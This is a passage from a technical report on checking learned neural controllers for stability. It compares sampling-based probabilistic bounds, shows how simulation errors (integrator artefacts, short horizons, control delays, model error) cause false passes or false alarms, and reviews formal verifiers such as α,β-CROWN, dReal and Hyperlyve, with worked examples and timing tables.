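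A simpler alternative is to train on 500 trajectories and test on the other 500. If the certificate passed on all 500 test trajectories, the bound would be about 2.3%, slightly better than any of the three results in two dimensions. The compression method is more useful when there are too few trajectories to set some aside for testing. It covers behaviour only up to a fixed number of steps, so it does not establish convergence to an equilibrium.

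Wu and colleagues consider systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances, and their guarantee covers only the next step. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the sampled data, if their procedure accepts the system, then for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, the system is still in the set one step later with probability at least 1 − α₂. One of their methods uses the scenario approach and needs a certificate that is convex in its parameters. Another allows more general certificates but usually needs more samples.

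Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at each step, but small probabilities add up. With α₂ = 0.001, a system could leave the safe set within 1,000 steps with probability 63%, even if it visited only states where the guarantee holds. They also say that the sampling distribution measures the size of the good region, not how often the system visits it. The fraction α₁ is therefore not the probability that the system's current state is bad.

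### Certificates that allow for disturbances

The guarantees for trajectories so far assume that the system follows exactly the same dynamics in use as in the samples. A real drone may be heavier than its model or meet a gust of wind. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) add a disturbance to the equation of motion and let an adversary choose it within a limit. The limit can be fixed, which suits noise, or proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, which suits errors in the model.

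For each sampled start, V must satisfy a decrease condition under every permitted disturbance. The condition is looser near the equilibrium, where a constant disturbance prevents exact convergence. The guarantee then bounds the probability that, for a new random start, V violates the condition under at least one permitted disturbance. It does not rule out the existence of such starts.

Under a strong form of incremental stability, this protection requires little extra data, and the error still falls roughly like k/n. But the adversary's power must be limited. In the system dx/dt = −ρx, an adversary who can add εx with ε > ρ makes the state grow without bound.

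Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a damped pendulum with 1,000 training trajectories. They trained an ordinary V on undisturbed motion and a robust V on disturbed motion, each to fall at a relative rate of at least 0.4. They then evaluated both on 1,000 new starts under four changes to the motion, one of which made the pendulum 10% heavier and 10% longer. Under every change, the robust V kept to this rate throughout all the trajectories, while the ordinary V did not keep to it throughout any. A slightly heavier pendulum with friction still comes to rest, so the ordinary V failed as a certificate even though the system itself did not fail. The training used an approximate adversary, which pushed in the direction that raised V fastest at each moment, so the experiment does not show that the robust V withstands the worst disturbance.

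The table compares what each method draws at random and what its guarantee covers.

| Work | Drawn at random | What has a small probability, with confidence 1 − δ | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on new trajectories | Starting states | A new trajectory fails the check | The simulated horizon |
| Boffi and colleagues | Starting states | V violates its condition along a new trajectory | The observed time interval |
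| Kong and colleagues | States | A new state violates the certificate's conditions | Single states |
| Rickard and colleagues | Starting states | The certificate fails on a new trajectory | A fixed number of steps |
| Wu and colleagues | States and disturbances | A new state has more than an α₂ chance of leaving the safe set | One step |
| Zhang and colleagues | Starting states | Some permitted disturbance makes V violate its condition | The observed time interval |

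### When a small failure probability is enough

For some uses, a small average failure rate is enough. A drone might take off 1,000 times a day above a safety net, from states that vary as they did in the test. A failure probability of 3 in a million would then mean about one failure a year, which may be fewer than its motors and sensors cause. The bound also takes relatively little computation in high dimension. On the same five-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues' scenario method took 31 seconds with a million samples, while their method for proving the conditions everywhere took 32 hours on a different computer.

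In one example, Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region until about 1.3% of trajectories entered it, so no correct method could prove the system safe. The direct check still gave an upper bound of 3.8% on the probability of failure. Wu and colleagues argue that for systems with unknown equations and disturbances, guarantees over long horizons are generally infeasible without prior knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics can change between nearby states. A later section covers proofs that use such limits.

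The starting states in use may not resemble those in the test. If no state is more than K times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure probability in use is at most K times the original bound. For a modest shift with K = 10, the new bound is 3 in 100,000. But if a drone in use always starts in one particular ball with 0.3 times the radius of the twelve-dimensional set, K is about 1.9 million and the bound exceeds 1. A million test trajectories had a 59% chance of including no start from that ball.

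Feedback can produce such a shift without anyone intending it. A planner might hand a drone over to the learned controller only when another controller is performing badly, so that most starts lie near the edge of the sublevel set. In an extreme case, a machine always restarts from the same position. If the controller fails from that position, it will fail every time, and the 3 in a million does not describe its failure rate. Engineers can record the states that occur in use and rerun the test on a sample of them. The resulting bound is valid as long as the pattern of use stays the same, but changing the controller or the planner may change that pattern.

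The average over random starting states is irrelevant if an adversary can choose the starting state. Someone who can push a drone into any state in the sublevel set can search for a single state from which it fails. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because their adversary chooses the disturbance after the starting state is drawn at random.

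## Errors that simulation itself can introduce

The bounds in the previous section assume that every simulated result is correct. If the simulator makes the same error on every trajectory, running more trajectories does not remove it, and the bound describes the simulator instead of the drone. Such an error can cause a false pass, where the check counts a trajectory as converging although the actual closed-loop system would not converge from that starting state, or a false alarm, where the check counts a trajectory as a failure although the actual system would converge.

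### Horizons that are too short

Consider two systems in the plane. In both, the state circles the target at one radian per second while its distance r from the target changes. With e = 10⁻⁶, the distance follows

- slow system: r' = −r((r − 1)² + e²)
- trapping system: r' = −r((r − 1)² − e²).

In the slow system, r always falls, so every trajectory converges to the target. In the trapping system, r' is zero at r = 1 − e and r = 1 + e, and positive between them. A trajectory from outside spirals in towards the circle r = 1 + e and never gets past it. This circle is a stable limit cycle, a closed path that nearby trajectories approach. Only trajectories that start closer to the target than 1 − e converge to the target.

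Starting from r = 2, both systems are near r = 1.001 after 1,000 seconds, and their distances from the target differ by less than one part in a billion. The slow system then takes about π/e seconds, or 36 days, to get past r = 1, where its inward speed is only about e². This time is the integral of 1/(s² + e²) over s = r − 1.

Whether the check gives a false alarm or a false pass depends on the pass rule. If trajectories must reach the target within 1,000 seconds, both systems fail, which is a false alarm for the slow one. If V = r² only has to keep falling during the simulation, both systems pass, which is a false pass for the trapping one.

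The usual test is to rerun the failures with twice the horizon. In the spring example, nearly all of them would pass if the horizon were doubled from 10 to 20. Here, doubling it would only bring both systems from 1.001 to 1.0005. At steps of 0.001 seconds, the slow system needs more than three billion steps to arrive, so a researcher who can't run that many should record the run as undecided.

The trapping system also shows that trajectories can reveal a failure that checks at separate states would probably miss. On the disc of radius 2, V rises only in the thin ring between 1 − e and 1 + e. The ring covers a millionth of the disc's area, and V rises there by at most 2 × 10⁻¹² per second. A test of the decrease condition at 100,000 random states would miss the ring about 90% of the time. However, no trajectory that starts in the ring or beyond it converges, and that region makes up 75% of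 the disc. The chance that ten trajectories from random starting states would all converge is therefore about one in a million. The previous section's small ball is the opposite case, since a million starting states could miss it.

### Integration errors

An undamped oscillator, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁, circles its equilibrium forever. A simulation can nevertheless show it converging. The backward Euler method uses the rate of change at the end of each step instead of the beginning:

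x(t + h) = x(t) + h·f(x(t + h)).

Engineers use implicit methods such as backward Euler because they stay stable at large steps. For a linear system with eigenvalue λ, each backward Euler step of size h multiplies the solution by 1/(1 − λh) (Lu and Tsai, 2025, *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*). An undamped oscillator with λ = ±i has constant amplitude, but with h = 0.01 each simulated step multiplies the amplitude by 1/√1.0001. After 1,000 seconds, or 100,000 steps, the simulated amplitude is e⁻⁵ of its initial value, about 0.7%. A convergence check with a tolerance of 1% of the starting distance would therefore wrongly pass the oscillator from every starting state.

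Forward Euler has the opposite error, making the oscillator's amplitude grow by a factor of about 148 over the same period at the same step length. A lightly damped oscillator that should lose 0.2% of its amplitude per second instead gains 0.3% per second, which is a false alarm about a stable system. Li and colleagues warn about false alarms from large steps, and this is one source of them. They add that the closed loop can be stiff while the controller is only partly trained, meaning that some parts of the state change much faster than others. The fastest part then limits the step length, even if the researcher cares only about the slow ones.

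*GA-Agent* (2026), a paper on tuning controllers with a language model, gives the limit for forward Euler as |λ|h ≤ 2. That rule is right for a real negative eigenvalue but allows steps that are too large for an oscillating system. If λ is complex with a negative real part, h must be below 2|Re λ|/|λ|². For the spring system, the limit on h is 1 instead of 2, and for the lightly damped oscillator it is 0.004.

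The two polar systems show how much the choice of method can matter. The table gives the results of simulating them from r = 2 in ordinary x₁ and x₂ coordinates with steps of 0.001 seconds.

| Method | Slow system | Trapping system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Converges after about 3.1 million seconds | Never converges |
| Forward Euler | Stays near r = 1.022 (false alarm) | Stays near r = 1.022 |
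| Backward Euler | Within 0.001 of the target after about 146 seconds | Within 0.001 of the target after about 146 seconds (false pass) |

Forward Euler adds a spurious outward drift of 0.0005r per second, and backward Euler adds an inward drift of the same size. Either drift is far larger than e², which is 10⁻¹². With backward Euler and a horizon of 1,000 seconds, every trajectory from the disc would pass in the trapping system, although 75% should fail. Both methods would need steps below 2 × 10⁻¹² seconds to get these systems right. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method suits them far better, because at steps of 0.001 its drift on a pure rotation is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second.

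To test for integration error, the researcher can rerun some of the trajectories with half the step and with a different method, and compare arrival times as well as verdicts. In the trapping system, the trajectory still passes when backward Euler's step is halved, but its arrival time rises from 146 to 204 seconds, which is too large a change for a converged computation.

Rounding becomes a problem if the steps are too small. Just above 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. A single-precision forward Euler simulation of r itself with steps of 0.001 would stop changing near r = 1.008 in both systems, because each update is too small to alter the stored number. Double precision removes this particular false alarm.

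A similar failure occurs in phase-locked loops, real circuits that use feedback to bring an oscillator into step with an incoming signal, without a neural network. Bianchi, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2015), in *Limitations of PLL simulation*, simulated one in MATLAB's Simulink. The loop locked onto the signal at the default accuracy setting, but when started from the same state with a relative error tolerance of 0.001 or smaller, it kept oscillating and did not lock. A SPICE-family circuit simulator also showed locking with its default settings and oscillation with one-millisecond steps. As in the trapping system, a stable limit cycle lies close to an unstable one, and a numerical step larger than the gap between them can jump across both.

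A run that finishes without an error message is also weak evidence that its results are correct. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a physics simulation of very dense matter in which a neural network did part of the calculation. When the program solved the radiation exactly at every step, the run crashed. When it did so only every 5th, 10th or 20th step, the runs finished but gave unphysical results. The original solver without the network completed the same period normally. A check that looks only for numbers that blow up would have rejected the crashed run, which exposed the problem, and passed the three with unphysical results.

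### Loose tolerances and small limit cycles

A trajectory can end close to the target without converging to it. Suppose the distance to the target follows r' = r(0.0001 − r²) while the state rotates. Every trajectory that starts away from the target settles on a circle of radius 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.05, they all pass the check, and neither a longer horizon nor a smaller time step would change the result. That may be good enough for a drone that only has to hover within a few centimetres of a point, but it is a false pass if the check is meant to show convergence.

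The choice of tolerance can also change the result when the target is not an equilibrium, as with Wang and Fazlyab's controllers. The controllers' output at the target should have been zero, but Li and colleagues measured 0.3733 for one system and −0.0633 for a Van der Pol oscillator. If the output of the oscillator's controller did not vary with position, the equilibrium would lie about 0.06 from the target. A trajectory that settled there would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 and fail with one of 0.01.

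Repeating the check with a tolerance ten times smaller, and a horizon long enough to reach it, reveals both problems. A test that needs less computation is to evaluate f at the target to see whether it is zero, then compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of f there. If f is zero and all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, trajectories that come close enough to the target converge to it. In the example with the small circle, the real parts are +0.0001, so the target is unstable.

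How close a simulated trajectory must get to the equilibrium before it can be counted as converging depends on how quickly the system departs from its linear approximation. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, estimate this distance. They find a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part and compare its rate of decrease with a bound on the second derivatives of f. The function decreases where the linear part dominates. A ball inside a sublevel set contained in that region would make a good tolerance, since any trajectory that enters the ball must converge.

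For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the calculation gives a radius of 0.0617 in rescaled coordinates. But it uses the largest second derivative found among sampled states, all within a radius of 0.04, so 0.0617 is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

An eigenvalue test at the target does not rule out limit cycles farther away. Bianchi and colleagues call such a cycle hidden if no trajectory that starts very near an equilibrium leads to it. The cycle in the trapping system is hidden because every trajectory that starts near the target converges to it. *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (2015) notes that hidden oscillations also arise in control systems for aircraft and launch vehicles whose inputs reach their limits (saturate). Many learned controllers have such limits by design, so simulations should start from states throughout the sublevel set, not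 only from those near the target.

### Trajectories that leave the range of the model

A simulator will usually keep computing a trajectory after it enters states that its equations were not meant to describe. If the trajectory then returns and converges, it passes the check, but the pass is false if the real system would behave differently in those states. Li and colleagues enlarge their training box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories reach, and then enlarge it further. For the drone in a vertical plane, the final box allows rotation at up to about 14 turns per second. Their equations leave out air resistance and let the thrust change instantly, which is reasonable near hovering but much less so for a drone spinning that fast.

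Starting states can also lie outside the valid range. One test in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) drew a joint angle uniformly from −π to π, although the joint's limits were −3 and 3. About 4.5% of the draws fell outside those limits, where the physics simulator MuJoCo pushes the joint back. These draws raised the largest discrepancy in the test from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. An automatic check could mistake that increase for a fault in the simulator.

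Simulated trajectories can exceed the physical limits of the real system. To detect this, evaluators can set the limits before the run, record the extreme value of every coordinate along each trajectory, and separately count the trajectories that exceed the limits. Whether those trajectories are failures depends on the real system and can't be determined from the simulation.

### Controllers that act at fixed times

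The equation dx/dt = f(x) assumes that the controller adjusts its output continuously. A digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its output constant in between. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal D, that receives new joint commands 50 times a second.

Suppose that x' = u and the controller is u = −120x. In continuous time, x shrinks very quickly. If the real controller updates only every 0.02 seconds, each update multiplies x by 1 − 120 × 0.02 = −1.4, so x changes sign and grows each time. A simulation that recomputes the controller every 0.001 seconds multiplies x by 0.88 per step, so it wrongly shows convergence. Reducing the time step, the usual fix for integration error, makes the simulated controller even less like the real one.

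*GA-Agent* computes the control once per integration step and holds it until the next. This is a sound way to model a digital controller if the step equals the controller's real update interval, but changing the step then also changes the controller. It is better to hold the control fixed for 0.02 seconds and integrate the physics in between with much smaller steps. A researcher can then test the integration by halving only the smaller steps, without altering the controller.

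Delays need the same care because they can change whether a controller converges. In the example, the controller u = −kx converges for k below 100 if it acts on the current reading, but only for k below 50 if its commands arrive one update late. Such a delay can go unnoticed in a program. Singh found that the released evaluation code for the learned simulator he studied fed in each command one step late, although the training code did not.

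### Disturbances that nobody simulated

The system x' = −x + x³ from the report's opening section converges to zero from x = 0.9. If a constant push of 0.2 is added, such as from a steady wind, the state grows without bound from the same start. From 0.5 it stays bounded but settles at about 0.21 instead of zero. Both starts pass a check that omits the push and fail one that includes it with a tight tolerance around zero, although from 0.5 the controller may be doing as well as possible. When disturbances are present, the pass rule should therefore require the state to reach and stay in a stated neighbourhood of the target.

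Drawing more starting states does not test a controller against other disturbances. Niloy and colleagues, for example, ran a million trajectories under a single pattern of change. Researchers can instead draw a new disturbance for every trajectory, which extends the statistical bound to disturbances drawn from that distribution. They can also search for the most harmful disturbance within a stated limit. A constant push is often a good one to try first because, unlike random noise, it doesn't average out.

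### Errors in the model

Even a perfectly integrated trajectory describes only the equations in the simulator. If these differ from the physical system, the result can be a false pass or a false alarm. A controller trained in the simulator makes false passes more likely, since training rewards any behaviour that works there, including behaviour that depends on a modelling error. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for research, reports that policies exploited inaccuracies in the simulator in early attempts to transfer them to the hardware. ("Policy" is the usual word for a controller in reinforcement learning.)

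Singh audited a simulator, a neural network that predicts ANYmal D's next state and then runs on its own predictions. He trained new versions on the 200 seconds of recorded walking that the developers had released, and then trained policies inside them. He tested the policies only in a physics simulation that he built himself, not on a robot. Every policy from a simulator he had trained from scratch either fell or stood still.

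Success inside such a simulator is hard to trust, partly because a second network decides whether the robot has fallen. The developers' code trains this network only on recorded states, not on the simulator's predictions, and the released recording contains no falls. A network trained on that recording therefore gets no examples of the falls it is supposed to detect.

Accurate short-term prediction was a poor guide to long-term accuracy and to whether the resulting policies worked. Simulators trained to predict one step ahead did better at one step than those trained on their own eight-step predictions, but their error was 2.6 times as large after two seconds. Singh also made 18 copies of the developers' trained simulator and adjusted them to data from his physics simulation. All 18 then predicted better than the original at one and at eight steps, yet 13 produced policies that failed. The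 simulator's uncertainty estimates ranked its errors well but were much too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected from well-calibrated estimates.

The pass rule also mattered, because a robot that stands still never falls and would get a perfect result if the test only counted falls. Singh instead scored how closely the robot followed its commanded speed and turning rate, which gave 0.942 for the developers' walking policy and 0.069 for standing still.

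A learned model can also be distorted by errors in the integrator used to train it. Lu and Tsai fitted a neural network to the motion of a damped pendulum, using a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method to compute the network's predictions. The predictions matched the data, but when Lu and Tsai solved the learned equation accurately, the swings grew instead of dying away. Rerunning a trajectory check on this model with a finer step would produce failures that are correct for the learned equation but false alarms for the pendulum. Lu and Tsai recommend training with the implicit midpoint method, which uses the rate of change halfway through the step and never makes a damped linear system grow or an undamped one decay.

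A model can be tested against known physical laws. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators* checks quantities such as energy for unexplained drift. With steps of 0.05, the method could trace an error of 0.1% to its source, but with the simulator's standard steps of 0.2, integration error hid even errors of 30%. It therefore makes sense to reduce integration error before looking for errors in the physics. Another test is to run a controller whose real behaviour is known. In a secondary analysis, Singh found that running the developers' policy inside each learned simulator ranked the simulators well by the policies they produced.

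Hu and colleagues require V to decrease under every model that could have produced their measurements. They assume that the motion is a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown weights, and that the measurement noise has a known limit. The decrease under the fitted model has to outweigh two penalties, one that grows with the noise limit and one that is large where the experiment gave little information. For an inverted pendulum with 50 noisy measurements, a solver proved that this condition holds everywhere in a box except in a small ball around the target, which they treated separately.

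A trajectory check can use the same idea by drawing a new consistent model for each trajectory, but it would test only those models. Neither version accounts for a force missing from the list of known functions. Hu and colleagues' guarantee allows for measurement noise but not for disturbances while the controller is running.

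## What formal verification proves, costs and leaves out

A trajectory check can miss a bad state, stop too early or integrate the dynamics inaccurately. Formal verification avoids all three problems because it bounds the decrease condition over whole sets of states without simulating trajectories. But the proof is about the model's equations, so it may not hold for the real system if those equations are wrong. Formal verification also takes far more computing time than simulation when there are many state variables, and it often proves something weaker than convergence to the target.

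### How verifiers cover every state

A sublevel set has a curved edge, but many verifiers accept only boxes, which give each state variable a lower and an upper limit. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the decrease condition to apply to a whole box. At every state in the box, V must be falling, above c₂, or below c₁. Here c₂ bounds the sublevel set, and c₁ bounds a small region around the target that the proof does not cover. Three families of verifier can then check the condition.

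Satisfiability solvers look for a state that violates the condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere in the box. dReal, the solver used in most work on continuous-time systems, computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. It discards boxes that cannot contain a violation and splits the others. Its answer "no solution" is a proof, but its other answer means only that a violation exists if the condition is tightened by a small tolerance. This can cause false alarms near the target, where V falls very slowly. In the spring example, the valid V falls at a rate equal to the squared distance from the target, so a tolerance of 0.0001 can cause a false alarm anywhere within 0.01 of it. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports that FOSSIL, a tool built on dReal, has to skip the region within about 0.0001 of the target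 for this reason.

Mixed-integer programming suits networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) divides the region into cells and bounds every neuron's input over each cell. A neuron whose input is always positive or always negative needs no further treatment. Each of the others gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the network is represented exactly. The solver then finds the largest change in V over the cell. If that change is negative, the condition holds throughout the cell. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2^k on/off combinations, although the solver can rule out many in groups. The physics is usually not piecewise linear, so the paper replaces it with linear upper and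 lower bounds, and a positive result may come from loose bounds rather than a real violation.

The third family, bound propagation with branch and bound, includes α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues use. It replaces every nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one above and one below. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line is ¾(z + 1). The verifier works backwards from the output, substituting these lines at each step, until it has a linear bound in the state variables alone. The maximum of this bound over a box is easy to compute because it occurs at a corner. If the bound is too loose to decide whether the property holds, the verifier splits the box and bounds each part separately.

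Before splitting the box, α,β-CROWN runs a gradient-based search for counterexamples and tries a single pass over the whole box. Each pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. α,β-CROWN can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" usually means that time ran out, which is not evidence that the controller fails.

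### One box from failure to proof

The spring system has two state variables, and its valid Lyapunov function V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² changes at the rate

(3x₁ + x₂)·x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)·(−x₁ − x₂).

Each product is one component of the gradient of V times one component of the motion. The sum simplifies to −(x₁² + x₂²), as before. The corresponding expression for a neural network rarely simplifies, so suppose the verifier has to work with the separate products.

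On the box where x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the crudest method bounds the two products separately. The first is at most 7 and the second at most −1, so the rate is at most 6, which doesn't show that it is negative. The bound is loose because the two products reach their maxima at different states. At (2, 1), where the first product is 7, the second is −12.

Linear bounds keep some of the connection between the products. If a is at least a_min and b is at most b_max, then

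ab ≤ b_max·a + a_min·b − a_min·b_max,

because (a − a_min)(b_max − b) cannot be negative. This gives 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 for the first product and −2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 for the second. The rate is therefore at most x₁ + x₂ − 2 throughout the box. At the corner (2, 1) this equals 1, so the verifier still cannot prove that V falls, although the true maximum is −1. There is a second upper bound of the same kind for each product, but even the best weighted average of the two only lowers the result to 0.

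The verifier now splits the box in half along x₁. The right half passes and the left half fails, so the verifier splits the left half in half along x₂, and both quarters pass.

| x₁ | x₂ | Upper bound on the rate | True maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 | Split along x₁ |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1.25 | −2.25 | Proved |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −1 | Split along x₂ |
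| 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | Proved |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Proved |

Three boxes now cover the original one, and V falls at every state in them. In this example the verifier halved the longest edge. α,β-CROWN can also choose the edge with the largest width times coefficient in the linear bound, since splitting that edge is likely to tighten the bound most.

Splitting a box that contains the target into smaller boxes cannot complete the proof, because at least one of them will still contain the target. The Lyapunov function's rate of change is exactly zero at the target, so an upper bound on the rate over that box can never be negative.

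### Why the gradient makes bounds loose

The linear bound on a product can be too high by as much as the width of one factor's range multiplied by the width of the other's. Halving every edge of the box roughly halves both widths, which cuts this error to about a quarter, but it doubles the number of boxes for every state variable. Three rounds of halving would reduce the error by a factor of about 64, but would produce 64 boxes in two dimensions, 262,144 in six and about 69 billion in twelve. A verifier may need far fewer boxes if it stops splitting wherever the bound is already good enough, but the number still grows with dimension.

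The spring example has only two products, and all their factors are linear. For a neural V, each component of the gradient contains products, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. The verifier must multiply each component by the matching component of the motion, which depends on the controller network, and add the results. Li and colleagues identify these multiplications as the main obstacle to verifying continuous-time systems in higher dimensions. In discrete time, the condition compares V at two successive states, so it does not involve the gradient.

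Li and colleagues tightened the bounds on the derivatives of two common activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), a bell-shaped curve. An existing verifier could bound it by bounding tanh, then the square, then the difference, but each step would add some error. They instead fit straight lines directly above and below the curve.

They also shortened the search for c₁ and c₂. Earlier methods found such thresholds by bisection, rerunning the whole verification for each trial value. As it runs, their verifier searches for counterexamples in the box with the worst bound. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂, whichever is nearer, just enough to exclude that state. This narrows the band in which V must decrease, so boxes that have already passed don't need to be checked again.

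### What decrease in a band guarantees

The theorem behind these proofs replaces the full decrease condition with one that leaves a hole around the target. Let Ω be the box of states, with 0 < c₁ < c₂, and suppose that

1. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every state of Ω where c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂;
2. at every state on the walls of Ω where V(x) ≤ c₂, the motion points into the box.

Then the parts of Ω where V ≤ c₁ and where V ≤ c₂ are both forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time.

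The larger set is forward invariant because V decreases where V = c₂ and the motion points inwards at the walls. As in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, the rate of change of V has a negative maximum, −η, in the band where V is between c₁ and c₂, so a trajectory can stay there for at most (c₂ − c₁)/η. Once the trajectory enters the smaller set, it cannot leave, because V would have to rise through c₁.

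Li and colleagues' formula omits the inner edge V = c₁, although their explanation includes it. Without that edge, a trajectory could approach V = c₁ forever and never reach it. In the tutorial, they also prevent this with a stronger condition, which requires V to fall at a rate of at least κV. A trajectory then reaches the smaller set within a time of ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, or about 4.6/κ when c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99.

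The theorem does not prove convergence to the target. In the earlier system, where the distance r from the target follows r' = r(0.0001 − r²), every trajectory that starts away from the target settles on a circle of radius 0.01. Yet V = r² falls wherever r is above 0.01, so the theorem holds with c₁ = 0.0002 and c₂ = 1. The proof would be correct even though no trajectory from the band would converge to the target. A trajectory check with a tolerance of 0.001 would reveal this failure because it tests what happens inside the hole.

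Li and colleagues need the hole partly because their V is the output of a sigmoid. It is always above zero, and its lowest point need not be exactly at the target. The gradient is zero at the lowest point, so V cannot be falling there. If that point is not the target, V must also rise along any trajectory from there to the target.

Their holes are small by volume, filling between 0.012% and 0.08% of the sublevel set in their examples with two state variables, and 0.003% for the cart with a pole. But in higher dimensions, a hole with a small volume can still be fairly wide. If the cart's hole had the same shape as the whole set, it would be about 7% as wide.

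For three systems with six state variables, none of 50 million sampled states landed in the hole. But most of the samples also missed the sublevel set, which fills only 0.2% to 0.4% of the box. If 100,000 to 200,000 samples landed in the set, the hole could still be about a sixth as wide as the set. The thresholds for these three systems come from a counterexample search, not a formal proof.

A second Lyapunov function valid throughout the hole would complete the proof of convergence. It can often be a quadratic function like the one Hu and colleagues used near the target. LyZNet, another verification tool, combines a quadratic function with a neural one.

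### Verification times

Li and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on their own trained networks. The times below are for one example of each system.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s |
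| Path tracking, large steering range | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s |
| Path tracking, small steering range | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | No verdict | 76,443 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | No time reported | 209,504 s, invariance only |

With two state variables, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster, partly because it can bound many boxes at once on a graphics processor, which solvers such as dReal make little use of. The speed did not carry over to higher dimensions. The cart has only two more state variables than the pendulum, but its proof took 21 hours, about ten times as long as training its networks.

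The 58-hour verification of the drone produced a much weaker result. Li and colleagues set c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.20001, so their proof that V decreases covers a band only 0.00001 wide. This shows that a drone that starts where V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it rights itself, since it could tumble inside the set indefinitely. The sublevel set they offer as a region of attraction extends to V = 0.89 in their example, and their evidence that it is one comes from counterexample search and simulation. They have no formal result for the drone with twelve state variables.

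Such an invariance proof can still be useful when staying in the set is enough to keep the drone safe.

### Newer verifiers and structured networks

Yarbrough and colleagues avoid multiplying two uncertain quantities by using a ReLU network for V. The network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and within each region V is a linear function plus a constant. Its gradient there is constant, so the verifier only has to bound a weighted sum of the components of the motion. Positivity is also easy to check, because V takes its lowest value in each region at a corner.

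Hyperlyve finds every region and checks each one separately, on many processors in parallel. It still uses linear bounds and splitting for the motion. It skips a box around the target that extends only 0.000001 in each direction, compared with a radius of about 0.01 for LyZNet.

The first version of the method, in *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), produced "verified" results that were not proofs. It checked the decrease condition with an optimizer that samples states and is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so any finite run could miss a violation. *Hyperlyve* nevertheless described the method as sound, meaning that it would accept only valid Lyapunov functions. Yarbrough and colleagues later replaced the optimizer with branch and bound and extended the method from one hidden layer to several.

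| Work | System | State variables | Learned controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cart with a pole | 4 | Yes | 76,443 s |
| Wayment and colleagues (no strict proof) | Two coupled oscillators | 4 | No | 1,519 s |
| Wayment and colleagues (no strict proof) | Ten separate equations x' = −x³ | 10 | No | 115 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Yes | 3,194 s |
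| Yarbrough and colleagues | Spread of an epidemic in a network | 10 | No | 77 s |

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The epidemic model has ten, but its equations are quadratic and its V has only 107 regions. Verifying the arm, which has four, took about 40 times as long, even though each joint angle and velocity was limited to ±π/8. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 neurons, and its equations contain sines, cosines and a matrix inverse. The number of regions can also grow very quickly with the size of V. Wayment and colleagues' network for the coupled oscillators had only 80 neurons but 876,655 regions.

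On the arm, FOSSIL and LyZNet reached the one-hour limit, and Li and colleagues' method stopped with an error during verification. The time limit makes the comparison less informative for hard systems, since Li and colleagues' proof for the cart took 21 hours. Wayment and colleagues allowed two hours. On one network for the coupled oscillators, α,β-CROWN checked 136 million boxes in a single part of the region without a conclusive result, while the first version of Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds. A counterexample can be confirmed by calculating V and its rate of change at that state, so the optimizer's weakness does not affect this result.

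Faster software is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking either positivity or decrease for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast in every case would also provide fast solutions to a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Individual networks can still be easy to verify, so researchers also try to train networks with this property.

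Ledesma Martin and Pauli use structured networks, which have positivity built in like Richards and colleagues' candidate, so only the decrease condition is left to verify. One of their designs, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, also keeps V between two quadratic functions:

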